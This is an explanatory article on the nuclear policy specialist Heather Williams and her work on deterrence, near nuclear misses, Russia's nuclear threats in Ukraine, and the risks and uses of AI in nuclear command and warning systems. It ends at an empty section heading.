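# Heather Williams on AI, emerging technology and nuclear stability

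## Heather Williams's career and the nuclear terms behind the work

Heather Williams is an American specialist in nuclear weapons policy. She directs the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. She studies arms control, how crises between nuclear powers escalate, and how newer technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), cyber operations and hypersonic weapons affect both. In most of this work, she asks when a new technology makes nuclear war more or less likely.

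In *Remaining relevant*, a policy paper for King's College London, Williams (2020) answered that the danger of a technology ultimately depends on its application. One of her examples is machine learning. Campaigners against nuclear weapons had warned that it could speed up warfare and leave leaders less time to decide whether to launch. Williams accepted that such risks exist, but thought that similar methods could also pick out the important items in a mass of intelligence, giving leaders a clearer view of an adversary and more time. Later in the paper she makes a slightly different claim, that the effect on risk "depends on the technology".

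*Written evidence submitted by Marina Favaro and Heather Williams*, given to the British Parliament, describes a paradox for the United Kingdom. A country that does not compete in these technologies risks falling behind, but many of them are potentially destabilising, so competing could make the world less safe.

### From the Pentagon to CSIS

Williams studied Russia before she turned to nuclear weapons. She took a first degree in international relations and Russian studies at Boston University, then a master's in security policy at George Washington University. She told Estes (2016), in the interview *Dr. Heather Williams*, that one graduate class on nuclear issues had hooked her. An early job at the Pentagon included giving briefings. From 2008, according to the European Leadership Network's *Heather Williams* page, she worked on US nuclear policy at the Institute for Defense Analyses,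 a federally funded research centre that serves the Department of Defense. She still held an adjunct post there in 2024.

Williams began her doctorate because the institute required one for promotion. Her subject was trust in arms control between the United States and Russia, and she chose King's College London because she wanted a supervisor who was not American and did not have Cold War habits of thought. She told Estes that stability between nuclear powers obviously has a psychological side, since leaders have to work out what an adversary intends. She returns to perception in her later work on technology, where much of the danger lies in one government misreading another.

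Williams was a research fellow at Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, while finishing her thesis, which she completed in December 2014. Until she left in January 2015, she led research on the main nuclear treaty and on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and co-wrote a report on near misses. She fundamentally disagreed with the political views of some advocacy groups involved in her project, but later considered the arguments with them a benefit.

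Williams then taught arms control, deterrence and disarmament at King's until 2022, as a lecturer and then a senior lecturer in defence studies. In 2018–19 she was specialist adviser to a House of Lords committee inquiry into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and disarmament. The committee concluded that irresponsible rhetoric and poor communication between nuclear-armed states created serious risks of nuclear use through misinterpretation and miscalculation. Williams quotes this finding in *Remaining relevant* as evidence that nuclear risk was a shared concern.

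Williams then held two fellowships in the United States, a Stanton Nuclear Security fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2020–21 and a research fellowship at Harvard in 2021–22, according to the Belfer Center's *Heather Williams* page. CSIS (2022) announced her appointment on 16 May 2022. The announcement highlighted three recent publications that introduce the subjects of her later work: a CSIS report on "integrated" arms control, an article with Jessica Cox on how AI could strengthen nuclear stability, and another article on limiting hypersonic glide vehicles. A rocket launches these warhead carriers, which then glide and manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

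Williams has spent much of her career close to government. The Belfer Center lists the US Department of Defense and the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office among the funders of her research, along with two private foundations, MacArthur and Carnegie. In the 2016 interview, she said that outside researchers can rarely tell a government client that it is asking the wrong question, but that she and her colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses had sometimes given answers that a client might not like. Readers may reasonably bear this in mind when her papers assume that nuclear forces will continue to exist. In her papers on the treaty, which MacArthur funded, she also presses the nuclear powers to be more open.

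In October 2022, ExecutiveGov (2022), a news site on the US government, listed Williams as a member of the State Department's International Security Advisory Board, which makes recommendations to the secretary of state. The Defense Science Board's *Heather Williams* (2023) biography describes her as a permanent subcommittee member of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. CSIS's *Heather Williams* page lists both posts as past but gives no end dates.

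Williams currently sits on the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which CSIS calls the Advisory Board on Disarmament Affairs. The board advises the Secretary-General on arms limitation and disarmament, and its members also serve as trustees of the UN's disarmament research institute, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Williams was not on the 2025 membership list (United Nations, 2025) but appeared on the list by January 2026. Other members include the heads of a Moscow research centre and of China's arms control association.

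In 2026 and 2027 the board is studying confidence-building measures, which are steps such as hotlines and advance notice of launches that make states less likely to misjudge each other. Its interim report, the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), says the intersection of new technologies and nuclear weapons needs urgent attention, and stresses human decision-making because of the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons. The board made these findings collectively, and none is attributed to Williams by name. Its final recommendations are due in June 2027.

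### The Project on Nuclear Issues

CSIS founded the Project on Nuclear Issues (PONI) in 2003 to bring younger people into a field whose experts had mostly trained during the Cold War. It serves specialists who make policy, design and maintain the weapons, or operate them. Williams has said the PONI community was important to her career.

The best-known programme is the Nuclear Scholars Initiative. CSIS brings graduate students and young professionals to Washington for a two-day workshop with senior experts each month for six months, and each participant completes a research project. According to the Scoville Fellowship, which places junior researchers at PONI, the project has trained 294 of these scholars and held 60 conferences with more than 700 presentations by newcomers. PONI also has a group for mid-career professionals. It publishes papers by younger specialists, including a collection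 by Green, Lissner and colleagues (2017), and its staff research deterrence, escalation, risk reduction, arms control and disarmament.

PONI has also held debates since 2009. CSIS says they are meant to bring out the assumptions behind each position and show exactly where the speakers disagree, without naming a winner. The January 2024 debate was about US nuclear targeting. A year later, Williams moderated a debate between two guests on whether the United States should rely more on AI in its nuclear command systems. Arguments that PONI has published or hosted can easily be mistaken for its director's opinions. In the 2025 debate, the guests made the arguments, while Williams introduced the motion, summarized both cases and kept time.

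### Deterrence, second strike and stability

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Cortino and Murphy write in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that any aggressor must expect losses it cannot accept. For example, a country that could destroy a neighbour's ports holds back because it expects to lose its own cities in return. The threat works only if that country believes that the neighbour's weapons would survive the attack and that the neighbour's leaders would use them.

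The first of those beliefs concerns second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Winnefeld (2019), a retired US admiral, treated it as the foundation of deterrence, which he considered stable when no country can succeed with a first strike. Submarines are the standard example, because an attacker that knows the position of every missile silo in a country may still face retaliation from a submarine it cannot find.

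Better technology can make a nuclear first strike more tempting even if nobody builds another warhead. Suppose a country has 100 missiles, each in a silo at a known location, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average ten missiles survive, and the chance that none does is about three in 100,000. If better sensors and guidance raise the attacker's success rate to 99 per cent, the average number of survivors falls to one, and the chance that none survives rises to more than one in three. A first strike that was close to suicidal becomes a gamble that a desperate leader might consider.

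Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more weapons. Writers do not always mean both parts. Giles David Arceneaux, for instance, uses the term only for the crisis part, to mean the ability of states to get through a crisis without a dispute escalating to nuclear use.

In the example above, better sensors damage both halves of stability. The attacker has more to gain from going first, so the defender has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them. In peacetime, the defender will also want enough missiles for ten to survive an attack again, which now takes 1,000 silos if it relies on silos alone. Its rival sees 900 new silos and builds more of its own. Williams (2024), in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, similarly argues that states that rely on nuclear weapons will insist on survivable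 forces and may improve their arsenals to keep them that way. A remedy for one half of stability can therefore harm the other. The extra silos restore the threat of retaliation but also feed the arms race. Moving the missiles to submarines would do less harm, as long as submarines stay hard to find.

### The treaty and the five recognised powers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, advance disarmament, and give members access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Mexico, for example, may run nuclear power stations under international inspection but may not build a bomb. In exchange, the states that already had nuclear weapons agreed to pursue disarmament. Williams notes more than once that this duty, set out in Article VI, also binds members without nuclear weapons, because they too develop technologies that could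 set disarmament back.

The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France. Diplomats call them the P5 because they are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Since 2009 they have held talks, known as the P5 process, on matters such as how open to be about their nuclear doctrines. The talks came to a standstill in 2018, Williams notes, after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned in England. The process leaves out four other nuclear-armed countries: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

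### Command and control: always and never

Missiles that survive an attack can deter one only if the order to fire can reach them. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. In the United States, a satellite or radar might detect what looks like a missile launch. Officers would then judge whether it is real and where the missiles are heading, and brief the president, who alone can authorise nuclear use. If the president gives an order, the system has to confirm that it is genuine and pass it to crews in silos, submarines and aircraft. All of this may have to happen within the flight time of an intercontinental missile, which Sarah Mineiro, a guest in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), put at 25 to 30 minutes.

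The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that nuclear command and control relies on 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Mineiro divided them into a layer that watches and communicates all the time and a "thin line" that has to keep working through a first strike and the response to it. The Department of Defense is replacing many of the parts, and the Congressional Budget Office has estimated that maintaining and modernising the whole system will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service.

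The system must ensure that the weapons can always be used on a valid order and are never used without one. The political scientist Scott Sagan calls this the "always/never dilemma", a phrase he credits to a colleague, Peter Feaver. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that US commanders "have been asked to do the impossible".

Most ways of meeting one demand make the other harder to meet. A government that fears an enemy could kill its leaders in the first minutes of a war can let local commanders fire on their own judgement, so that retaliation will follow even if the capital is destroyed. But many more people can then start a nuclear war, some of them with poor information and under great pressure. Arceneaux argues that delegating this power early in a crisis endangers strategic stability. Extra locks and codes have the opposite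 fault, since each one can fail when a valid order arrives.

### What counts as an emerging technology

In the 2024 King's College paper, Williams adopts a definition of emerging technology from the researchers Marina Favaro, Neil Renic and Ulrich Kühn. It covers technologies, scientific discoveries and "technological applications" that are still immature or not yet widely used and that people expect to have a major, perhaps disruptive, effect on peace and security between states.

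The word "applications" matters in that definition because it covers new uses of established technologies. Factories have used 3D printing for years, but printing parts for a secret nuclear weapons programme would be a new application with serious consequences. Williams lists it as a possible route to the bomb that no state has yet taken. AI fits the definition in the same way because the technology is already widely used, but its military uses are still taking shape.

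The second half of the definition depends on a forecast, so it is hard to decide which technologies belong in the category. Russia has fired hypersonic missiles at Ukraine, but Williams still counts such weapons as emerging. A "major" effect also need not be harmful. Satellite imagery good enough for an inspector to confirm that a country is keeping its promises may also help an attacker find that country's missiles.

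## Uncertainty, near misses and how conflicts escalate

In 2018 Williams published "Strategic Stability, Uncertainty and the Future of Arms Control" in the journal *Survival*. She discussed the same subjects in a Fletcher Security Review interview, *Challenges Technologies Pose to U.S.-Russia Arms Control*, where she starts from the premise that emerging technologies make strategic stability more complex. During the Cold War, a planner could judge stability largely by counting the missiles that would survive an attack. Cyber operations, AI and precise conventional weapons add new ways to damage a nuclear force or its command system, and they are much harder to count.

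This complexity leaves governments unsure what the new weapons would do in a war. Williams thought nobody yet knew whether the weapons would be stabilising. A country with weaker forces might use them to strengthen its deterrent or gain an advantage, but they might also let countries rely less on nuclear weapons.

Governments are also unsure what their rivals mean, and Williams gave social media as an example. She doubted that a tweet could start a war, but thought that when relations are bad enough, governments are likely to misread signals of every kind. She considered most official posts bluster and thought a government would probably miss a serious one.

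Nikolai Sokov, an arms control specialist, describes how a government that is unsure of its rival's capabilities tends to plan for the worst case and modernise its own forces, which worries the rival in turn.

Williams presents arms control, which she distinguishes from disarmament, as a partial remedy. She values it as a way to gain insight into an adversary's arsenal and reduce risk. Nelson (2018), in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*, similarly writes that policymakers have long used arms control to reduce uncertainty. Williams did not expect many more treaties, because Russia had violated the 1987 ban on ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and the US Senate was unlikely to ratify another. She expected unequal exchanges and confidence-building measures instead. She put the balance between deterrence and dialogue at about 90 to 10, but said new leaders, a close call or simply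 time could shift it.

Wolfsthal (2020) argues that arms control agreements lasted from 1972 to the mid-2000s because Washington and Moscow shared a definition of strategic stability, and that each has since lost confidence that the other still wants it. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, would abandon strategic stability as a framework. She says it has become a hindrance because it treats arms control as mainly a technical matter of adjusting forces to stabilise deterrence. Williams pays more attention to distrust and misreading than the approach Gallagher criticises, but she keeps strategic stability as the main test. She told the Fletcher Security Review that disarmament was a worthy aim as long as pursuing it did not undermine strategic stability.

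### Thirteen cases of near nuclear use

In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams, Benoît Pelopidas and Sasan Aghlani (2014) collected 13 incidents from 1962 to 2002 in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. They left out accidents with the weapons themselves, and they excluded the Berlin crisis of 1961 because the evidence suggested that deliberate hedging by both sides had driven it. Four of the 13 cases date from October and November 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis or just after it.

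"Too Close for Comfort" drew on declassified documents, interviews and testimony, and warned that its 13 cases of near nuclear use might be only a small part of the total. It found no reported incident in China but did not treat this as evidence of safety, because governments that release more information, such as the American and British ones, can look more accident-prone than those that release none.

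In one case, the Soviet submarine B-59 was near Cuba in October 1962 with nuclear torpedoes on board. If depth charges ruptured the hull, its officers could fire them without an order from Moscow, as long as three senior officers agreed. The US Navy was dropping practice depth charges to make submarines surface. Washington had told Moscow, but nobody had told the submarine crews. When the charges hit B-59, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff and thought war might already have begun. He declared that they would attack: "We will die, but we will sink them all." Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for instructions, and the submarine surfaced. On the squadron's three other submarines, a launch would have needed only the agreement of the captain and the political officer.

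The best-known case took place in September 1983. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people, and according to a later Chatham House account, both superpowers' arsenals were close to hair-trigger alert. On the night of the 25th, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering a supervisor's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight an alarm sounded, and the system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. When Petrov checked, it kept confirming the report. Protocol required him to inform his superiors at once, since the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate.

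Petrov doubted the alarm because, under Soviet doctrine, a first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because the system could not find the missiles' jet trails. He reported a false alarm, although he was not certain, and it took another 15 to 20 minutes to become clear that he was right. He later suggested that reflected sunlight had caused the satellite to register launches.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that individuals have prevented nuclear use several times, often by disobeying protocol. They credit "prudent judgment", which includes recognising what one does not know and which they distinguish from both training and raw gut feeling. They think Petrov's scientific background helped him question the data, but concede that someone higher up might have reached the same conclusion.

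This finding is hard to reconcile with another in the same study, that decisions are safer when more people take part. Petrov may have reduced the danger by keeping an unconfirmed attack warning from his superiors. The study acknowledges this conflict but does not resolve it. Its main recommendation, which avoids the conflict, is that governments lower alert levels to give whoever has to decide more time. It also advises against large military exercises when relations are tense.

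### How close the close calls were

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais thinks accounts like this exaggerate the danger. In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), he examined dozens of alleged nuclear crises and technical incidents since 1945 and rejected the idea that the world had survived by luck. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible and careful, and that even the more serious incidents were not very close calls. On this view, the safeguards include officers who question satellite warnings.

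Several of the 13 cases fit this view well. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced a warning of 220 Soviet missiles, and then of 2,200. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was about a minute from informing the president when an aide called to say that no other warning system had detected them. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), duty officers outside the main warning centre could compare its analysis with direct data from some of the sensors, shown on separate displays. The Israeli case from 1973 hardly looks like a near miss. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked for preparations for a nuclear demonstration, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused.

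Other cases fit less well. On 27 October 1962 an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the US Air Force sent two fighters armed with nuclear-tipped missiles to escort it home. Each pilot flew alone and could physically fire without anyone else's consent, so only the pilot's discipline prevented an unauthorized launch. Podvig (2025) considers it inevitable that a system as complex as the Soviet arsenal would produce accidents or false alarms, some of them potentially catastrophic.

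The absence of nuclear war after these incidents cannot settle the dispute. If each of the 13 incidents had an independent 5 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of getting through all of them would still be about 51 per cent. If the risk was 1 per cent each time, it would be about 88 per cent. A record without nuclear use is therefore unsurprising whether the safeguards were very good or only fairly good.

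Lewis and colleagues go too far when they write that nuclear use was certainly more probable than people had expected. They acknowledge that nobody will ever be able to quantify how close the world came. Even the basic facts are sometimes unclear. In one chapter they date Brzezinski's phone calls to June 1980, but in another they seem to attach them to a 1979 false alarm. A follow-up by Chatham House (2022) on uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decisions accepts that experts still disagree about which incidents were close calls. The cases do support the claim that on a few occasions the earlier safeguards failed and the outcome depended on one or two people with very little time.

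### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

The false alarms of 1980 and 1983 began with faulty equipment or data. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, writes about real attacks that the victim misunderstands. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), he notes that nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, networks and bases. Because of this sharing, which he calls entanglement, an attack on one may look like an attack on the other.

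Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war. An American early-warning satellite helps US forces intercept conventional missiles and also detects nuclear launches. China disables it with a cyber attack to let more of its conventional missiles through. American officers see the satellite go dark but do not know why. A country preparing a nuclear first strike would also want to disable the satellite, so they may fear that such a strike is coming. If they disperse bombers or raise the alert level as a precaution, China may conclude that the United States is about to use nuclear weapons. Even an intrusion meant only for spying could start this sequence if the victim mistook it for sabotage.

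*Escalation through Entanglement* calls this mechanism "misinterpreted warning". A second mechanism, the "damage-limitation window", works even if the victim understands what the attacker is doing. A country that expects to lose more of its sensors may feel pressure to act while it can still limit the damage from a possible nuclear attack. American policy could add to the danger. A draft nuclear policy from the first Trump administration allowed for a possible nuclear response to an attack on US satellites, according to The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*.

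Williams draws on this argument. In 2021 evidence to Parliament, she and Favaro warned that cyber or anti-satellite attacks on command systems could lead an adversary to unintentionally push a conventional war past the nuclear threshold. Acton thinks the risk is growing, and in the Nautilus Institute's *For Better or for Worse* he points to improvements in the cyber, anti-satellite and precision weapons that threaten these shared systems. He considers unilateral remedies the most promising, and some are simple, such as making military planners aware of the problem.

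No war has yet tested the satellite scenario. B-59 is a partial precedent, since American crews were using a conventional signal on a vessel that carried nuclear weapons. But shared systems alone do not make escalation likely, since nuclear and conventional systems were already side by side during the Cold War (Peczeli and Bahney, 2021). Uncertainty could also make leaders more cautious, because a government that does not know how far a cyber attack will spread may decide not to launch it. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that much depends on how a network is built. Highly centralised systems can create incentives for deliberate escalation, while complex and entangled ones make inadvertent escalation more likely.

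### Competing in destabilising technologies

Governments that understand these risks still have reasons to develop the technologies. The 2021 evidence described this dilemma for the United Kingdom and reported a survey intended to find out which technologies matter most. Favaro and Williams gave 61 experts a shortlist that included AI-powered cyber operations, hypersonic missiles, satellite jamming and deepfakes. The experts scored each technology for its effects in a crisis, such as whether it could help to deliver a disarming first strike or spread false information, and for the obstacles to developing it over the next ten years. The results fell into four groups, which the researchers labelled distort, compress, thwart and illuminate.

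Specialists surveyed in 2021 expected technologies that distort information to be both the most influential in a crisis and the most likely to spread. Deepfakes and satellite jamming are cheap and easy to use, and they can make a government doubt what it sees. One worry raised in the paper is that someone could compromise a state's classified data feeds, so that its leaders stop trusting their own intelligence agencies. The paper also cites a King's College study in which Williams and Alexi Drew found that open societies are especially vulnerable to disinformation on social media and advised leaders to stop tweeting during crises. Because the survey records only expectations, it cannot show how a real government would react to a convincing fake.

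Favaro and Williams advised Britain to judge each application separately, work with companies and allies, and press other nuclear powers to be more open about their doctrines. They suggested, for example, a civilian system for tracking objects in orbit, perhaps with radars in the Falklands and northern Scotland, because civilian data is easier to share than military data. The system might help a government tell a collision with debris from an attack. These measures would make misunderstandings less likely, but the evidence gives no rule for when Britain should give up a useful weapon because of the danger it would add in a crisis.

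Competition can also become an end in itself. In *Avoiding nuclear anarchy*, Williams (2018) recalled a Cold War satire whose characters judge a nuclear weapon by whether it makes the Soviet Union waste money on a similar one.

### Russia's war in Ukraine

New weapons may also make a government too confident. *New Precision Strike Weapons in the Russo-Ukrainian War* cites Favaro and Williams (2023), *False Sense of Supremacy*, as arguing that Russia's faulty expectations of technological supremacy helped to cause its invasion of Ukraine by making a swift victory seem likely. Global Challenges Foundation (2025) has since applied the phrase "false sense of supremacy" more widely, to nuclear-armed states that believe their advanced capabilities let them control escalation.

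Russia expected a short war. According to Williams, Hartigan and colleagues (2023), in *Deter and Divide*, it meant to topple the Ukrainian government within 72 hours. But it could have been overconfident for reasons unrelated to technology, such as poor intelligence about how hard Ukrainians would fight. Showing that technology made the difference would require knowing what Russian leaders believed about their weapons before they invaded. The political scientist Caleb Pomeroy, whom *New Precision Strike Weapons* also cites, describes nearly the opposite of overconfidence, with leaders of powerful states seeing threats everywhere and overreacting. The war has given little reason to trust technology to make fighting predictable. Kunertova and Herzog (2024), in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog*, looked at weapons and tools ranging from hypersonic missiles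 to cheap drones and found that confusion in war had changed but not gone away.

*Deter and Divide* examines how Russia used nuclear threats after the war started. The CSIS team compiled a data set of Russian nuclear activities and Western responses over the first 18 months. CSIS's *The Long Shadow*, which draws on the same research, puts the total at nearly 450 statements, announcements and other events. The team then compared the timing of the threats with battlefield events.

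Putin made the first implicit threat as Russian troops crossed the border, and three days later put nuclear forces on "high combat alert". US officials saw no change in those forces. The threats peaked in October 2022, when Ukrainian counteroffensives had put the Russian army in danger of collapse. Russian officials suggested they might use nuclear weapons to defend annexed territory. They then claimed Ukraine was preparing a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material, and Western governments feared this was a pretext. The rhetoric softened in November. In 2023 Russia turned to other forms of pressure, suspending its part in the New START treaty, which limits long-range nuclear weapons, and announcing it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus.

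Williams and colleagues conclude that Russia's nuclear threats may have deterred NATO from intervening and slowed military aid, but did not stop the aid from growing. CNAS (2023), another Washington institute, reached a similar view of Russia's aims. The timeline is also relevant to the argument about supremacy, because the threats grew as the conventional campaign failed, as one would expect of an overconfident attacker. But they began on the first day, when Russia still expected to win quickly, so they were part of the original plan as well as a response to failure.

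The reason for the calmer tone in November is less certain. The CSIS paper *Deter and Divide* attributes it partly to Western warnings and to India and China, which publicly opposed nuclear use for the first time that autumn. A Chatham House analysis finds China's influence plausible but adds that Moscow may simply have noticed that its threats were losing their effect. Both explanations fit the timing, and *Deter and Divide* itself says it is unclear how foreign messages affected Putin's thinking.

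Counts of threats also depend on what researchers include. Perkovich (2026) cites a 257-page German index of threat-related statements and responses up to June 2023 and a Voice of America tally of 135 threats up to December 2024. The CSIS total includes Western responses, so it is not a count of Russian threats alone.

The study advises Western governments to make Moscow certain of retaliation for any nuclear use but to leave the form of that retaliation unclear. This keeps their options open and avoids commitments they might not want to carry out. It also requires Russian leaders to interpret a deliberately vague warning correctly, possibly while their army is collapsing.

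## AI in nuclear command and human control over nuclear use

Williams thinks AI could help give leaders better information, which might lead them to misread fewer warnings. Jessica Cox and Williams made this case in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021), an article in *The Washington Quarterly* on how AI can strengthen nuclear stability. In the 2024 King's College paper, Williams summarised their suggestion as better situational awareness during a crisis, which means knowing what an adversary's forces are doing, noticing an attack and telling real attacks from false alarms.

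The year before the article, Williams had argued in "Remaining relevant" that machine learning could help leaders by sorting intelligence to pick out the important items, finding patterns and anomalies, and predicting how an adversary would respond to a particular action. Suppose a rival moves mobile missiles out of their bases during a crisis. Software that has compared years of satellite pictures might show that the same units leave every spring for an exercise. If leaders learn this within an hour instead of a day, they have less reason to fear an attack and more time to ask questions.

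Prediction is the weakest part of the argument because analysts have very few nuclear crises on which to test a forecast of what a leader will do next, whereas they can test pattern-finding software on old satellite pictures. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, is more hopeful. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) urges the Pentagon to use large language models to understand how conflicts escalate, but thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

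Most writers on the subject are more pessimistic than Cox and Williams. For *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) used the chatbot Perplexity to search for work published since 2022 and got several hundred results, most of them negative. A chatbot search is a rough measure, and Lin left out writing by the US military and work on arms control.

Better situational awareness also carries risks. For most of the nuclear age, specialists saw almost no downside to it, according to Hersman, Younis and colleagues in the CSIS study *Under the Nuclear Shadow*. But newer tools can enter an adversary's territory or networks to collect information, for example by drone or by hacking. The adversary may see this as a provocation or as preparation for an attack, even if the information reassures the government that collected it.

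### From a satellite to a president

If an American satellite detects bursts of heat over an enemy's missile fields, software has to distinguish rocket plumes from fires and reflected sunlight. In CSIS's January 2025 debate, Sarah Mineiro said that missile-warning systems already used AI to process images and signals of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* says AI's role will grow first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

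AI can mislead at this first step because nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms can be false. For example, the chance of a real attack on any night of the crisis might be one in 10,000, and the software might detect 99 per cent of real attacks and give a false alarm on one quiet night in 1,000. Ten million such nights would bring 1,000 attacks, of which the software would catch 990, and about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real. An officer who knows that the software is wrong on just one quiet night in 1,000 could easily assume that an alarm means an attack is almost certain.

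If an independent radar with the same error rates as the satellite also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 99 per cent. But if both systems use software trained on the same simulated attacks, they may make the same mistake, and the second alarm adds little evidence.

Officers then need to know where the missiles are going. Mineiro wanted AI to work out flight paths quickly, because an intercontinental missile leaves the president less than half an hour to respond. If software cuts three minutes of analysis to one, the president gains two minutes, though leaders could spend them arguing about the software. Mineiro's opponent, Paul Scharre of CNAS, agreed that gaining time was an admirable goal, but thought a machine's recommendation might only add confusion if leaders did not know whether to trust it.

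Meanwhile, intelligence analysts are trying to explain why the enemy would attack. A language model might help by summarising intercepted messages, but it might also misread one or repeat a forgery the enemy planted. When the president hears a short briefing with a few options, nobody in the room may know which sentences came from a machine. The president still makes the decision, but relies on an alarm, flight paths and an explanation that AI has shaped.

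### Over-trust and missing data

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to stop looking for its mistakes, a habit called automation bias. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, considers it central to the risks of nuclear AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid. People with the aid, which was very reliable but not perfect, did worse than those without it. They missed events it failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

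The experiments were not about nuclear warning, but something similar happened in war in 2003, when the crews of highly automated Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre told the CSIS audience that the crews were nominally in control of a system they did not understand. Horowitz worries that a future Petrov would be less likely to doubt the computer.

AI for nuclear warning also has almost no real examples to learn from, so developers would have to train it on simulated attacks. Scharre argued that it would then fail in a real crisis, when its users needed it most. He contrasted it with self-driving cars, which engineers can test on the roads where they will be used. Self-driving cars have also had accidents during development, and nobody could tolerate accidents in nuclear command.

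Scharre based part of this case on the AI of January 2025, which he called "terrible at adapting to novelty". Models have become much more capable since then, so that judgement needs new tests. But progress in AI cannot supply the missing data from real nuclear wars. A better model may reason well about an unfamiliar warning, but officers still could not check its error rate under real conditions before they relied on it.

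In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, published in June, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited an article they had published two years earlier and reported that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of command networks, but the Pentagon was concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI for analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran.

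Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, sees these ordinary uses as part of the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive, even if AI never enters the nuclear command system. A program that identifies objects in drone footage may feed a report on enemy troop movements, which may feed an assessment of whether the enemy is preparing for nuclear war. A small early error can grow as it passes from one report to the next. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, and asks for detailed studies of systems next to nuclear command as well as inside it.

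Mineiro and Shanahan seem to disagree about whether nuclear command systems already use AI. Mineiro said that AI was already in use across almost the whole command system, while Shanahan wrote eight months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to integrate it directly. Much of the difference probably comes from what they mean by AI. Mineiro used a broad legal definition, and her examples included designing computer chips and processing satellite signals. Shanahan was more concerned with newer systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. Anyone who proposes to "keep AI out" of nuclear command would first have to specify which meaning they intend.

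### States that fear for their second strike

Horowitz does not think AI makes nuclear war more likely everywhere or at all times. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after accidents and disappointments, until experience brings their trust into line with its performance. Too little trust is also dangerous, because officers may ignore a warning algorithm that correctly identifies a false alarm, and so lose the benefit Cox and Williams hoped for.

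Horowitz's main prediction is that governments will be more willing to automate if they doubt their second-strike capability. A government that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of an attack may accept an unreliable machine because it thinks waiting for a person is riskier, while one that is sure its weapons would survive can keep slower, more human procedures. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than the United States. He also points to Russia's interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that President Putin described in 2018. Accounts differ on whether Poseidon exists and how close Russia is to deploying it.

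Horowitz says the evidence on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems is nascent at best, so this remains a prediction. If he is right, it limits the argument for AI as a source of stability, because the countries best placed to use AI carefully already feel fairly safe, while those under most pressure would use it more dangerously. Their choices could also affect everyone else, since a false alarm in Pyongyang would threaten Seoul and Washington however careful American officers had been.

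AI can also create the insecurity that Horowitz describes. Shanahan considers it especially destabilising for a country to track a rival's mobile missiles and submarines with AI, because the rival could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate. Horowitz doubts that tracking will work that well. An attacker would have to find all the mobile launchers at once, send their positions to its own weapons and hit them before they moved. At sea, underwater drones have limited power and poor communications. But a worried government may react to what it thinks its rival can see, and it has little way of checking.

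### The 2025 debate

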